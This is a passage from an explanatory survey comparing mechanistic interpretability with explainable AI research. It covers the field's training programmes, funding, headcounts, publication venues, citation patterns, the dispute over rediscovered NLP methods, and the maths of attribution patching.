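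Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applied a simplified version of circuit tracing to GPT-2 to study how the model completes a sentence about a war that lasted "from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be above 11. Some features raised the probability of larger numbers only when the starting year ended in a number near 11, while others did so for any starting year. One feature favoured even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

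These replications make it much more likely that the method finds real structure. They provide little evidence about the specific claims on Haiku, because small models don't do many of the things that made the original study interesting. According to the joint review, the behaviours studied so far are often less exciting than Haiku's.

### How people entered the field

Many newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers were often drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk to humanity and that understanding the models better could reduce it. A researcher with this motive has a reason to care about a model's internal workings even if nobody has asked for an explanation of its outputs.

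Online guides let people enter the field without a degree in the subject. One of the most popular was written in 2022 by Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the language model reading lists in such guides often started with work from 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could easily miss the older academic research.

The main training programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which has paired newcomers with experienced mentors since 2021. Its summer 2024 group had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, with a ten-week research phase in Berkeley, California. Subjects included mechanistic interpretability, testing and supervising models, and AI policy. Scholars from that group wrote several papers on sparse autoencoders, and one scholar co-founded Decode Research.

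Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations and careers to where they do the most good, gave out millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic research, including grants from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. These grants are small beside a technology company's research budget, but they can pay for a student's first project or a year of independent work, which company budgets usually don't. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the field's funding and popularity with students also led some NLP researchers to call their own work mechanistic. They add that some of the money could disappear if the people worried about catastrophic risk lost faith in the approach.

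### How many people work on it

The best available headcount comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists organisations doing technical research on AI safety. The analyst looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what they call an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents, in which two people working half-time count as one. The list has 67 active organisations with 604 full-time equivalents. Ten of these organisations carry the label "Interpretability", and their numbers add up to 122, about a fifth of the total:

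| Organisation | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Simplex | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2 |

Anthropic and Goodfire account for more than half of the 122, and the two university groups for 17. But the analyst gave each organisation a single label, which leads to both undercounting and overcounting. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is missing because the company's 30 safety researchers appear under a general heading. All 40 of Anthropic's researchers are counted under interpretability, although the company also does other safety research. Academics who study language models without a link to AI safety are mostly missing too.

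A commenter noticed that the analyst's estimates for past years had risen since an earlier version, and suggested that the true current numbers might be 50% to 100% higher than estimated. For interpretability, that would mean about 180 to 245 people. The analyst replied that part of the rise came from a simpler calculation that assumes each organisation has always been its present size. The revisions are therefore weak evidence of an undercount today. A total of 100 to 250 people in the safety-minded part of the field seems plausible for 2025, and including academic NLP groups would raise it.

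### Whether to publish

Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their work on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people discuss risks from AI. They rarely posted it on arXiv or submitted it to conferences, partly because their readers were already on the forums and researchers who weren't pursuing academic careers had little to gain from months of peer review.

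Some also argued that publishing was dangerous, because understanding why a network works may help someone build a more capable one, and most people who read machine learning papers are trying to do that. Once a result is online, it can't be withdrawn. By early 2023 there was a real example to debate, because the designers of H3, a new type of language model, had drawn on Anthropic's work on induction heads.

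There was little evidence of harm, since most advances in AI had come from larger models and trial and error, and very few from interpretability. But that may only be because the tools were still weak. A method good enough to reveal deception in a model might also show developers how to improve it. Some researchers therefore proposed deciding case by case, sharing risky findings first with a small trusted group and publishing everything else.

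Nanda opposed secrecy because mechanistic interpretability could make AI safer only if other people could check the results and build on them, and newcomers could find them. He also thought that a project too dangerous to publish was probably the wrong one to start.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford University, calls for methods with a clear path from analysis to better models, and cites studies of attention that led to fundamental improvements. Some forum members feared such improvements, but the paper's academic audience sees them as proof that interpretability is useful.

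The case for academic review had more direct evidence. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher, complained that a paper on controlling language models ignored about five years of related work, including direct precedents and better baselines, the simpler methods against which researchers measure a new one. Other NLP researchers complained that mechanistic researchers had reinvented existing methods. Forum readers comment quickly and often in detail, but many had learned the subject from the same guides and would probably have missed the same gaps. A reviewer from NLP was more likely to notice them. Belinkov urged mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP conferences, but they mostly chose general machine learning conferences.

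Anthropic still publishes much of its work on its own site. Fear of helping competitors is one possible reason, but some of the work also doesn't suit a conference paper. The Haiku study comes with interactive graphs that wouldn't fit into one, and other results are too slight for a paper. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), a monthly series, the team shares some findings it is unlikely ever to write up and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

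### Who sets the agenda and who writes the papers

The author lists of four prominent works differ widely in how lab-centred they make the field look. The last column counts authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

| Work | Type | Authors | At the three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* (2020) | Research programme | 6 | 6 |
| *Circuit Tracing* (2025) | New method | 27 | 27 |
| *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) | Review | 29 | 5 |
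| *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) | Survey | 27 | 1 |

*Open Problems*, by Sharkey and colleagues, has contributors from 18 organisations, counting a joint post at two London universities as one. Besides the five at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, six worked at Apollo Research, nine at universities and nine at other non-profits and start-ups. If "lab-centred" means that company employees write most of the literature, this list is evidence against that description. But the list isn't a representative sample, because a review gains authority from having authors at many institutions, which gave the organisers a reason to invite people widely. A report on Claude's internals, by contrast, will naturally come from Anthropic.

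The companies' influence is clearer in what other people choose to work on. Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, scholars in the 2024 MATS group, wrote a paper with Nanda on BatchTopK, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They changed a design that OpenAI researchers had brought to language models, compared the result with a design from Google DeepMind, and tested it on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2. A count by lead author would place this paper outside the companies, even though they supplied the problem, the rival methods, the models and one of the authors.

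Companies can shape the agenda this way because they have the largest models and the staff to try expensive methods first, and because they decide which models and tools to release. Funders also have some influence. For example, Apollo Research wrote up *Open Problems* on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Outsiders have more say over how the field judges its methods. In their survey, Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for testing mechanistic claims, including the companies' own, and argue that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is still largely untested.

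## Where each field publishes

Explainable AI (XAI) researchers publish widely in journals and conference proceedings that the citation indexes cover. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have relied more on company websites, forums and workshops without proceedings, which the indexes mostly leave out. Where a paper appears also affects who reviews it, who reads it and which year it is counted in. The division is not strict, since XAI has long had a place at the leading machine learning conferences, and by 2026 mechanistic papers were appearing at XAI workshops.

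### Journals and specialist conferences

Two of the best-known reviews of XAI appeared in broad technical journals: Adadi and Berrada's in *IEEE Access* in 2018, and one by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues in *Information Fusion* in 2020. Applied papers tend to go to journals in their own subject. A hospital team that uses SHAP to explain a stroke model will usually submit to a medical journal because it wants doctors to read the result. The reviewers there can judge whether the risk factors make clinical sense, but they may know less about how SHAP scores can mislead. Journal articles are fairly easy to count because each is indexed, but they are harder to keep up with because few people read medical, engineering and finance journals together.

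Researchers who study how people react to explanations often publish at conferences on human-computer interaction, such as CHI, or on fairness, such as FAccT. Reviewers there expect different evidence from reviewers at machine learning conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and found that 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model does. They note that user studies are more common in human-computer interaction, and suggest that machine learning researchers avoid them because such studies are slow and expensive.

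The same tool can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. At CHI in 2020, Kaur and colleagues reported that data scientists could be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused. A faithfulness test wouldn't have revealed this, because it involves no users.

XAI has also had its own annual meeting, the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence, since 2023. The organisers accepted 96 of 224 submissions (43%) for the 2025 meeting in Istanbul, according to the publisher's description of the proceedings, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They accepted 95 of 204 (47%) for the 2024 meeting in Valletta. The 2025 proceedings fill five volumes and include sections on healthcare, finance and law, computer vision, counterfactual explanations and human-centred explainability.

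*The 4th World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Barbon, 2025) invited submissions for 2026 from psychologists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. Its many topics range from fuzzy logic, one of the field's oldest sources, to human rights and agriculture. At least two committee members review each paper. Review is single-blind, so reviewers normally know who wrote a paper, but authors don't learn who reviewed it. Papers were due by 1 February and reviews by 20 February, a short time to review articles of up to 24 pages. Authors may not submit a paper that is under review elsewhere.

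A second specialist conference, EXPLAINS, publishes its proceedings in the same Springer series, and one of its three areas is social and legal issues. Researchers can therefore build a career in XAI on reviewed and indexed papers without submitting to a machine learning conference, but machine learning researchers who follow only their own conferences may never see the work.

### Explainable AI at the leading machine learning conferences

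NeurIPS published more XAI papers than any other conference in Nauta and colleagues' sample from 2014 to 2020, with especially large increases in 2018 and 2020. The number of XAI papers at AAAI, a general AI conference, also rose substantially. XAI was therefore already appearing at a top machine learning conference while mechanistic interpretability was still getting started.

The result doesn't show where most XAI research appeared, because Nauta and colleagues searched only 12 computer science conferences, which didn't include CHI or FAccT. NeurIPS is also very large, so it could have the most XAI papers even if they weren't an unusually large share of its programme.

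Machine learning conferences seem to favour new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of the conference papers proposed one, and only 18% dealt with feature attribution. Yet when they surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 70.6% had used feature attribution. The survey is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Still, the wide gap suggests that conference programmes are a poor guide to which tools people use. A hospital that uses SHAP can publish the results in medical journals, but NeurIPS reviewers would probably expect something new.

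User testing is similarly weak in the older sample. Of the 312 papers that introduced a method, 22% included a user study. About 16 papers, or 23% of those with a user study, involved experts in the subject, such as doctors judging medical explanations.

### From web articles to workshops

Mechanistic interpretability researchers at first published mainly in *Distill*, on Anthropic's website and on the forums. A forum post can reach the people working on a problem within a day, and anyone can read it, but the discussion that follows is hard to find later. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes replications, criticisms and negative results scattered across blog posts, Twitter threads, Discord servers and private messages. Some disappear when somebody deletes a thread or server, and others reach only people who already follow the right researchers.

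Peer review doesn't solve this problem by itself. Lan and colleagues describe two reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third team later showed that both were partly right and that their experiments weren't comparable. The reviewers of either paper could hardly have resolved the conflict, because it became clear only when someone compared the two papers.

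Lan and colleagues therefore want continuous reviewing on a shared platform, which they compare to LessWrong with extra functions. Researchers would attach replications and objections to a paper at any time, and experts would turn the recurring lessons into guidelines, which could also help conference reviewers who don't know the field. The proposal keeps the speed of the forums and adds a searchable record. Its weakness, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge, is that it needs many participants, and busy researchers get little credit for checking other people's experiments.

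Workshops gave the field a more formal outlet. The first at a major machine learning conference was at ICML 2024 and received over 140 submissions. Its speakers were Chris Olah, David Bau, Jacob Steinhardt and Asma Ghandeharioun. The second, at NeurIPS 2025, had over 600 attendees, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third. The third, at ICML 2026 in Seoul, received about 800 submissions and accepted just under 200, or almost a quarter, according to an organiser. One participant recalled a different acceptance rate, so these numbers are less certain than the World Conference's published ones.

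Submissions rose nearly sixfold in two years, from 140 to 800, but the eligibility rules also changed. The organisers of the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. The 2026 organisers welcomed papers already accepted for ICML's main conference, according to the workshop's newsletter, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). In both years, the organisers allowed papers that were under review elsewhere. Some of the 800 would have been ineligible in 2024, though it isn't clear how many. Even if a third were, the remaining 530 or so would still be almost four times the 2024 number.

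### Whether the field needs its own conference

A workshop has to be selected again each time it runs. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) report choosing 44 workshops from 247 proposals, up from about 150 proposals the year before. They thought about 70 would have made great workshops, so their final choices depended partly on their own taste. They also had to decide whether to bring back an established workshop or let a new group run one on the same subject. The ICML list included the Mechanistic Interpretability workshop but no workshop with "explainable" in its title.

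NeurIPS (2026) selected 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, to be held from 11 to 13 December 2026. None has "mechanistic" in its title, though one is called "XAI4Science". Two others are "Interpretability as a Science", about understanding language models, and "Interpretability for Discovery", about finding new knowledge inside AI models. Papers on mechanistic interpretability would probably fit into either, but a researcher who wants to meet the whole field can't count on every large conference having a workshop named after it.

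Some people in the field argue that it has outgrown workshops and needs its own conference. The 2026 workshop accepted just under 200 papers, about twice as many as the World Conference on XAI accepted in 2025, though the workshop's papers could be unfinished or already accepted elsewhere. A conference could offer a fixed date, proceedings that citation indexes can include, and reviewers who know the methods.

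There is also a good case against a separate conference for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers can already submit finished work to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where other machine learning researchers may see it. A separate conference would draw most of its reviewers from the community that NLP researchers had criticised for overlooking earlier work. XAI researchers publish both at their own conference and at the large ones, which suggests that a separate conference doesn't have to replace the others. The bigger gain would probably be the permanent record, and the organisers could get some of that by publishing proceedings for the workshop.

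### The outlets NLP researchers already had

NLP interpretability researchers had peer-reviewed venues before most mechanistic interpretability researchers sought them. BlackboxNLP, a workshop attached to computational linguistics conferences, has run since 2018. The main ACL conference has had a track for interpreting and analysing language models since 2020, the year the Circuits articles began.

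Mechanistic researchers mostly published outside NLP venues, partly because many of them came from outside NLP. Barez and colleagues report that people often treated work on language and work on vision as separate, even where the questions and techniques were similar. When mechanistic researchers did want academic review, general machine learning conferences were the natural choice for those who didn't see themselves as linguists.

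By 2025 that division had weakened. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for that year, and several use the tools of mechanistic interpretability. One presents circuit-tracer, an open-source library for finding circuits made of features. Another introduces a test of how readable sparse autoencoder features are. A third uses a sparse autoencoder to find and switch off the features that make a language model leak email addresses from its training data, which cut the leakage from 5.15% to zero while the model kept over 99.4% of its usefulness.

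Other BlackboxNLP papers use mechanistic methods to study linguistic questions. One examines phrases beginning with "with", which can name an instrument or describe a noun. After "the girl saw the man with", the next words could be "a telescope" or "a beard". The researchers found that Google's Gemma-2 was much more likely to continue with an instrument. By rescaling the output of a single attention head, they cut the share of instruments to 33% and raised the share of descriptions to 36%. The workshop also accepted a study of feature attribution in transformers and several papers that examine only a model's answers, so publication there is little indication of a paper's method.

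Some mechanistic work now also appears at the main ACL conference. In a June talk, Jin and Harrasse (2026) listed papers from ACL 2024, 2025 and 2026 on how competing mechanisms inside a model determine its answer, for example when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned.

### What each outlet leaves on record

The same amount of work can produce very different counts, depending on what the outlet keeps. The table compares five outlets.

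| Outlet | Who checks the work | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| World Conference on XAI | At least two reviewers, single-blind | Springer proceedings |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | Reviewers on the public site OpenReview | A journal article |
| XAI workshop at CVPR | Workshop reviewers | A paper with page numbers in the workshop proceedings |
| Mechanistic workshop at ICML | Reviewers who don't know the authors' names (2024 rules) | No proceedings |
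| Company website or forum | Colleagues and commenters | A web page |

Workshop papers are the hardest to classify. In their survey, Barez and colleagues colour citations orange for formally published work and green for work without formal peer review. They colour workshop papers green, along with preprints and blog posts, although reviewers at the ICML 2024 workshop, which Barez helped to organise, judged papers without knowing who had written them. They warn against treating green as a sign of low quality, since some of that work comes from leading organisations that may have checked it carefully. Counting only the orange citations would exclude Anthropic's reports on its own site as well as minor forum posts.

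Forum posts can also be cited as if they were formal publications. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites a 2022 post on sparse autoencoders by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge as "In AI Alignment Forum, volume 6, pages 12–13", although the Alignment Forum is a website and has no volumes. The post was worth citing because it came out a year before the papers that made sparse autoencoders popular for language models. But software that sorts references by format could mistake it for a conference paper, and a search for the post itself in citation indexes would probably find nothing.

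One piece of research may also appear several times. Under the 2026 rules, a team could post a preprint in May, present it at the ICML workshop in July and publish it at NeurIPS in December. Adding up all three outlets would count the work three times, while counting only main-conference papers would include it once, or not at all if NeurIPS reviewers rejected it. Repeat counting is less of a problem for World Conference papers because the conference bans parallel submissions, though researchers can still post them as preprints.

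A paper's publication year can also depend on which date is used. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, went online in January 2025, and the reviewed version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. Both dates fall in the same year, but a paper posted in June would often not be published until the next. The library record for a volume of the World Conference's July 2025 papers gives 2026 as the year of publication, so a count by year could put them in either. These differences matter more for mechanistic interpretability because it has so few indexed papers.

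Even at the large conferences, the count of mechanistic papers depends on what the organisers record. Khanbayov and Kurban found their 100 mechanistic papers from 2025 at only three of the five conferences they examined. At a conference without author keywords, a paper on circuits would have counted only if its title contained "mechanistic interpretability".

### Papers that cross over

The two fields mix most clearly at explainable AI workshops. The Computer Vision Foundation's page *The 5th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (2026) lists 14 papers from that year's CVPR. Judging by their titles, four are mechanistic. Two use transcoders, one uses activation steering, and one offers a "mechanistic analysis" of a way to protect pictures from image generators. The rest include tests of how stable feature attributions are and studies of face recognition. Fourteen papers are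 too few to estimate a trend, and "mechanistic" in a title can mean almost any close look at how something works. The transcoder papers are better evidence of mixing because the method comes directly from the mechanistic community.

Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin, two established XAI researchers, take up a mechanistic tool in the steering paper, "From Attribution to Action". Both helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a prediction backwards through a network to score each pixel. The paper's title presents steering as a next step after attribution, in an application designed around its users.

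Smaller events are similarly open to mechanistic interpretability. *Accepted Papers*, from the XIR Workshop on explainability in search systems, lists a paper on going from "mechanistic probes" to controlling how language models rank documents. Jin and Harrasse spoke at Imperial College London's XAI seminar about circuits and a software library for cross-layer transcoders. In ENNS's *Explainable Neurosymbolic AI (X-NeSy)*, the organisers of a session on combining neural networks with logic and programs invited papers from "related fields, including mechanistic interpretability", so they welcomed the work but evidently saw it as coming from outside XAI.

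The World Conference has been slower to adopt the name. Neither the section titles of the 2025 proceedings nor the topics in the 2026 call include mechanistic interpretability or circuits. The call does include autoencoders and the extraction of automata from recurrent networks, an older type of language model. An automaton is a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states, and researchers in the 1990s tried to describe what a trained network does by finding an automaton that behaves the same way. Barez and colleagues see that research as a forerunner of today's circuit discovery. The list of topics is also open-ended, so a mechanistic paper could find a place at the conference, but its authors would have to work out where it belonged.

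There is less evidence of XAI researchers moving in the other direction. Ghandeharioun, who spoke at the 2024 mechanistic workshop, had earlier worked on counterfactual explanations for image classifiers, but was by then studying the internals of language models. The workshop's organisers invited any work that improved the understanding of model internals, even if it wasn't traditional mechanistic interpretability. That would include concept vectors but not LIME or the general form of SHAP, which many applied XAI papers rely on.

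## How far the fields cite and borrow from each other

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often papers in explainable AI (XAI) and mechanistic interpretability cite each other. Indirect evidence suggests that mechanistic researchers know the standard XAI methods and mostly mention them to contrast with their own, but have also borrowed some of the mathematics. There is less evidence about how often XAI researchers cite work on circuits. The loudest complaints about ignored work came from researchers in natural language processing (NLP) interpretability, which is closer to mechanistic interpretability than most of XAI is.

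### Citation measures and the effect of size

The most direct measure is the cross-citation rate, the share of one field's citations that go to the other field. Analysts also use two indirect measures:

- Shared references: two papers that both cite Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 study of image classifiers share a reference, even if neither cites the other. Many shared references mean that two papers draw on the same earlier work.
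- Co-citation: this counts the later papers that cite two works together. If many papers cite LIME alongside *Zoom In*, the article that opened the Circuits series, their authors presumably see the two as related.

Analysts can learn little about new papers from co-citation, which takes years to build up, but they can compare reference lists as soon as the papers appear.

Cross-citation rates are misleading if one field is much bigger than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool contains 1,900 XAI papers and 100 mechanistic ones, and that all of them choose their references from the pool at random. Mechanistic papers would then send 95% of their citations to XAI, and XAI papers would send 5% of theirs to mechanistic work. Nobody in this example favours their own field, yet XAI looks almost closed to outsiders. The remedy is to divide the observed rate by the rate expected from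 random citing:

$$\text{relative rate}=\frac{\text{observed cross-citation rate}}{\text{other field's share of the pool}}$$

If the observed rates are 20% and 0.5%, the relative rates are

$$\frac{0.20}{0.95}\approx0.21\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.005}{0.05}=0.10$$

Mechanistic interpretability researchers seem 40 times as willing as explainable AI researchers to cite the other field before the correction, but about twice as willing after it. The corrected figures also show that both fields cite each other far less than expected by chance.

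Unlike rates, raw counts can be compared directly to see which field cites the other more, as long as the reference lists are about equally long. If every paper has 20 references within the pool, the 100 mechanistic papers make 2,000 citations, of which 400 go to XAI. The 1,900 XAI papers make 38,000 citations, of which 190 go to mechanistic work. Random citing would have produced 1,900 citations in each direction, because the larger field makes more citations but has fewer papers in the other field to cite.

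Age matters as well as size. An XAI paper from 2018 couldn't cite the Circuits articles, which began in 2020, so the pool should contain only papers that were already out when the citing paper appeared. If that pool held 980 XAI papers and 20 mechanistic ones, the expected rate for an XAI paper would be 2%, not 5%, and an observed 0.5% would give a relative rate of 0.25, not 0.10. Including later papers would make the older field look more insular than it is.

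Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied a similar divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, using another kind of baseline. In 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. To test whether this could be chance, they kept the co-author network fixed, shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random a thousand times, and recalculated the share each time. The network was far more divided under the real labels than under the shuffled ones. The same procedure would work for citations between XAI and mechanistic interpretability.

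Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship rather than citations because people cite for many reasons. That objection is fair, since a mechanistic paper that mentions LIME only to dismiss it still raises the cross-citation rate. But co-authorship misses cases where a researcher takes a method from another field without working with anyone in it, which is roughly what happened in some of the examples below.

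### The nearest measurements

Jacovi mapped citations within XAI up to December 2022. The collection has no category for mechanistic work, but it shows how often each discipline cites the others. XAI papers in computer science cite those in psychology and mathematics more often than the reverse. Citations between computer science and engineering are about even, while medicine and the remaining disciplines cite computer science far more than it cites them. This fits a division of labour in which psychologists supply ideas about what people want from an explanation, and doctors use tools that computer scientists built. Some of the imbalance may be due to age, because medical XAI papers tend to be recent and had plenty of earlier computer science to cite.

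Jacovi also found that citations to another discipline can be concentrated in very few works. One paper, "Accountable Algorithms", received 44.4% of the citations that XAI papers in computer science made to legal papers. For philosophy, ten works received 32%. A cross-citation rate between XAI and mechanistic interpretability could be misleading in the same way if most XAI papers that cite mechanistic work cite the same one or two articles. Jacovi's collection ends in 2022, so it is unsurprising that the ten computer science papers that XAI researchers in computer science cite most all predate the Circuits articles. LIME received the most citations, at 1.4%, followed by SHAP at 1.0%.

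In the citation map that Toner and Acharya used, an older division separates a group of 548 papers on language models from the main interpretability cluster. They judged about 16% of the language-model papers, or roughly 90, relevant to interpretability, and called this estimate especially tentative. They found it hard to say whether research on how networks represent language counted as interpretability.

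The separate cluster suggests that people who studied language models before 2021 cited each other more than they cited work on saliency maps and LIME. Most of them were probably NLP researchers, since mechanistic interpretability had barely begun. So when mechanistic researchers moved from images to language in 2021, they entered an area already fairly separate from mainstream XAI.

The largest citation study in this area, *From Insights to Actions* (2024), covers NLP. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues started with every paper published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. They added all the papers that these cite or that cite them, for a citation graph of 185,384 papers. Software assigned the added papers to conference tracks, such as machine translation or interpretability and analysis, based on their titles and abstracts. In two checks, it was right about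 whether a paper belonged to interpretability and analysis 78% and 88% of the time.

Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the interpretability track, but this isn't strong evidence of wide influence. Interpretability is a small part of NLP, so most of its citations would come from outside even if papers cited each other at random. Mosbach and colleagues report that the track doesn't stand out from others on this measure. Their more informative measure is the probability that a random interpretability paper has more citations than a random paper from another track in the same year. This probability was 57.1% against machine translation in 2023, when only the tracks on ethics and large language models did better than interpretability.

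Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability. Of those who didn't, 60% said interpretability research gave them research ideas. Respondents who did work on it were more sceptical about how much it had contributed to progress in NLP. Some respondents named mechanistic papers and blog posts among the works that had influenced them, which shows that these had reached academic NLP by 2024.

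The study can't show how often XAI and mechanistic researchers cite each other, because its definition of interpretability covers both fields and much other analysis of language systems. It also started from only two conferences, so it could have missed influential work that appeared at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, or on the forums.

### What surveys of each field cite

Recent surveys of mechanistic interpretability mention LIME and SHAP, but mainly to show what falls outside the subject. Barez and colleagues give attribution methods a short section, explaining that these identify which inputs matter but not how the network uses them. They also cite critiques of saliency maps and compare those critiques with the later debate over whether a model's attention explains its answers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who place mechanistic interpretability inside XAI, also use LIME and SHAP as examples of shallower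 methods.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, has a narrower scope. It excludes "purely surface-level explanations" and methods that perturb a black box, a description that fits LIME and the general form of SHAP. Its criteria allow foundational and closely related work, so it could still cite either method as background. But someone who entered the field through this review would learn little about how XAI researchers came to distrust some of their own tools.

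On the XAI side, Moshkovitz and colleagues cite the Circuits articles, Anthropic's work on transformers and its 2023 report on sparse autoencoders. They count mechanistic interpretability as part of XAI, so by their definition a LIME paper that cites *Zoom In* is citing its own field. Rabiza cites a paper on automated circuit discovery and several forum posts, including one that criticises mechanistic work.

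Moshkovitz and colleagues set out to assess the whole subject, and Rabiza wrote about mechanistic explanation, so both had an obvious reason to cite circuits research, but neither paper is a general survey of XAI. A hospital team that uses SHAP to explain a stroke model has no such reason. Applied papers like that make up much of XAI, so the average XAI paper probably cites little mechanistic work, even if the field's specialists follow that work closely.

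Mosbach and colleagues separate citations that give background from those that use a method or compare results. The most influential interpretability papers in their citation graph received mostly background citations. Mechanistic surveys also mention LIME as background. These mentions show that the researchers know the method exists, but experiments are better evidence of whether the fields borrow methods from each other.

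### The dispute over rediscovery

Mechanistic interpretability researchers began submitting to academic conferences in larger numbers around 2023, and NLP researchers soon complained that they were presenting old results as new. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected these complaints, mostly from social media. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Others said that particular findings weren't new or that people studying language models didn't engage with the NLP literature.

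Saphra and Wiegreffe support the complaint with a history of the methods. By 2020, NLP researchers had linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax and bias, and had traced grammatical relations in the attention patterns of language models. They had also argued over whether a correlation between an activation and a concept is any evidence of what the model does. Mechanistic researchers later had much the same argument about sparse autoencoders.

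According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, defenders of mechanistic work replied that their detailed accounts of how a model computes something gave deeper insight. For example, earlier studies had described individual attention heads that behaved predictably, whereas Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads explained how heads work together to continue a pattern. Mechanistic researchers also used interventions to test their readings of attention patterns more often than earlier researchers had. And they worked at a different scale, since sparse autoencoders can extract millions of features without anyone choosing in advance what to look for.

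Mechanistic interpretability researchers made causal tests more common but didn't introduce them. Many earlier neuron studies had used interventions to check their findings, although few were designed around them. By 2021, NLP researchers had also developed amnesic probing, which removes a piece of information from a model's activations to test whether the model was using it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that circuit analysis was new in computer vision but directly continued existing research in NLP. That seems right, and it explains how both sides could be sincere, since researchers from vision had no particular reason to know the NLP literature.

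This argument was with NLP researchers and doesn't simply extend to XAI. Few people claim that LIME or SHAP anticipated circuits. A better question for XAI is whether mechanistic researchers learned from the failures of saliency methods.

### Activation patching before 2022

The history of activation patching supports the complaint about missing credit. Nanda's 2022 guide credited the technique to Meng and colleagues, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, separate teams led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Vig's team looked for the parts of a language model that carried gender bias. Geiger's team studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and tested whether it handled negation by a simple internal procedure.

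The earlier teams also intervened on activations and studied real language models, so neither scale nor causal testing separates the 2022 paper very clearly from their work. Meng and colleagues did ask a different question, because they were looking for where a model stores facts.

Meng and colleagues also cited Vig's 2020 work as a source for their analysis, so they didn't rediscover the technique. But the guide's error could spread easily, because people who learn a technique from a guide tend to cite whatever paper it names. A citation count would then include a mechanistic paper's citation of Meng and colleagues but not the influence of Vig's work.

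### Gradients for finding circuits

Mechanistic researchers have openly borrowed the mathematics behind saliency maps. A saliency map for an image classifier uses gradients, which measure how fast the score for a label such as "zebra" would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Barez and colleagues point out that the same calculation works on a network's internal activations, and researchers now use it to search for circuits.

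The attraction is speed. Exact patching needs a separate run for every activation, so in GPT-2 XL, with its 48 layers, a prompt of 100 word pieces would take 4,800 patched runs. The shortcut, known as attribution patching, estimates all these effects from one clean run, one corrupted run and a single backward pass, which computes every gradient at once:

$$f_{\text{patched}}-f_{\text{corrupted}}\;\approx\;(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\nabla_a f$$

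Here f is the output of interest, such as the approve logit minus the deny logit in the loan example, and a is the activation a researcher would otherwise patch. The gradient ∇ₐf comes from the corrupted run.

In that example, patching layer 20 on the last word raised the logit difference from −2 to +1.5, a gain of 3.5. Suppose for simplicity that the activation consists of just two numbers, (2, 1) in the clean run and (0, 2) in the corrupted one, and that the gradient is (1.5, −0.2). The difference between the runs is (2, −1), so the estimate is

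$$2\times1.5+(-1)\times(-0.2)=3.2$$

This is close to the true gain of 3.5. It won't always be so close, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and a patch may be large.

Attribution patching uses almost the same formula as TCAV, the XAI method that tests whether a classifier relies on a concept such as stripes. TCAV multiplies the gradient by a concept vector, while attribution patching multiplies it by the difference in activations between two runs. TCAV users report the result as part of the explanation, whereas researchers looking for a circuit can use it as a first filter that takes little compute, then patch the most promising components properly.

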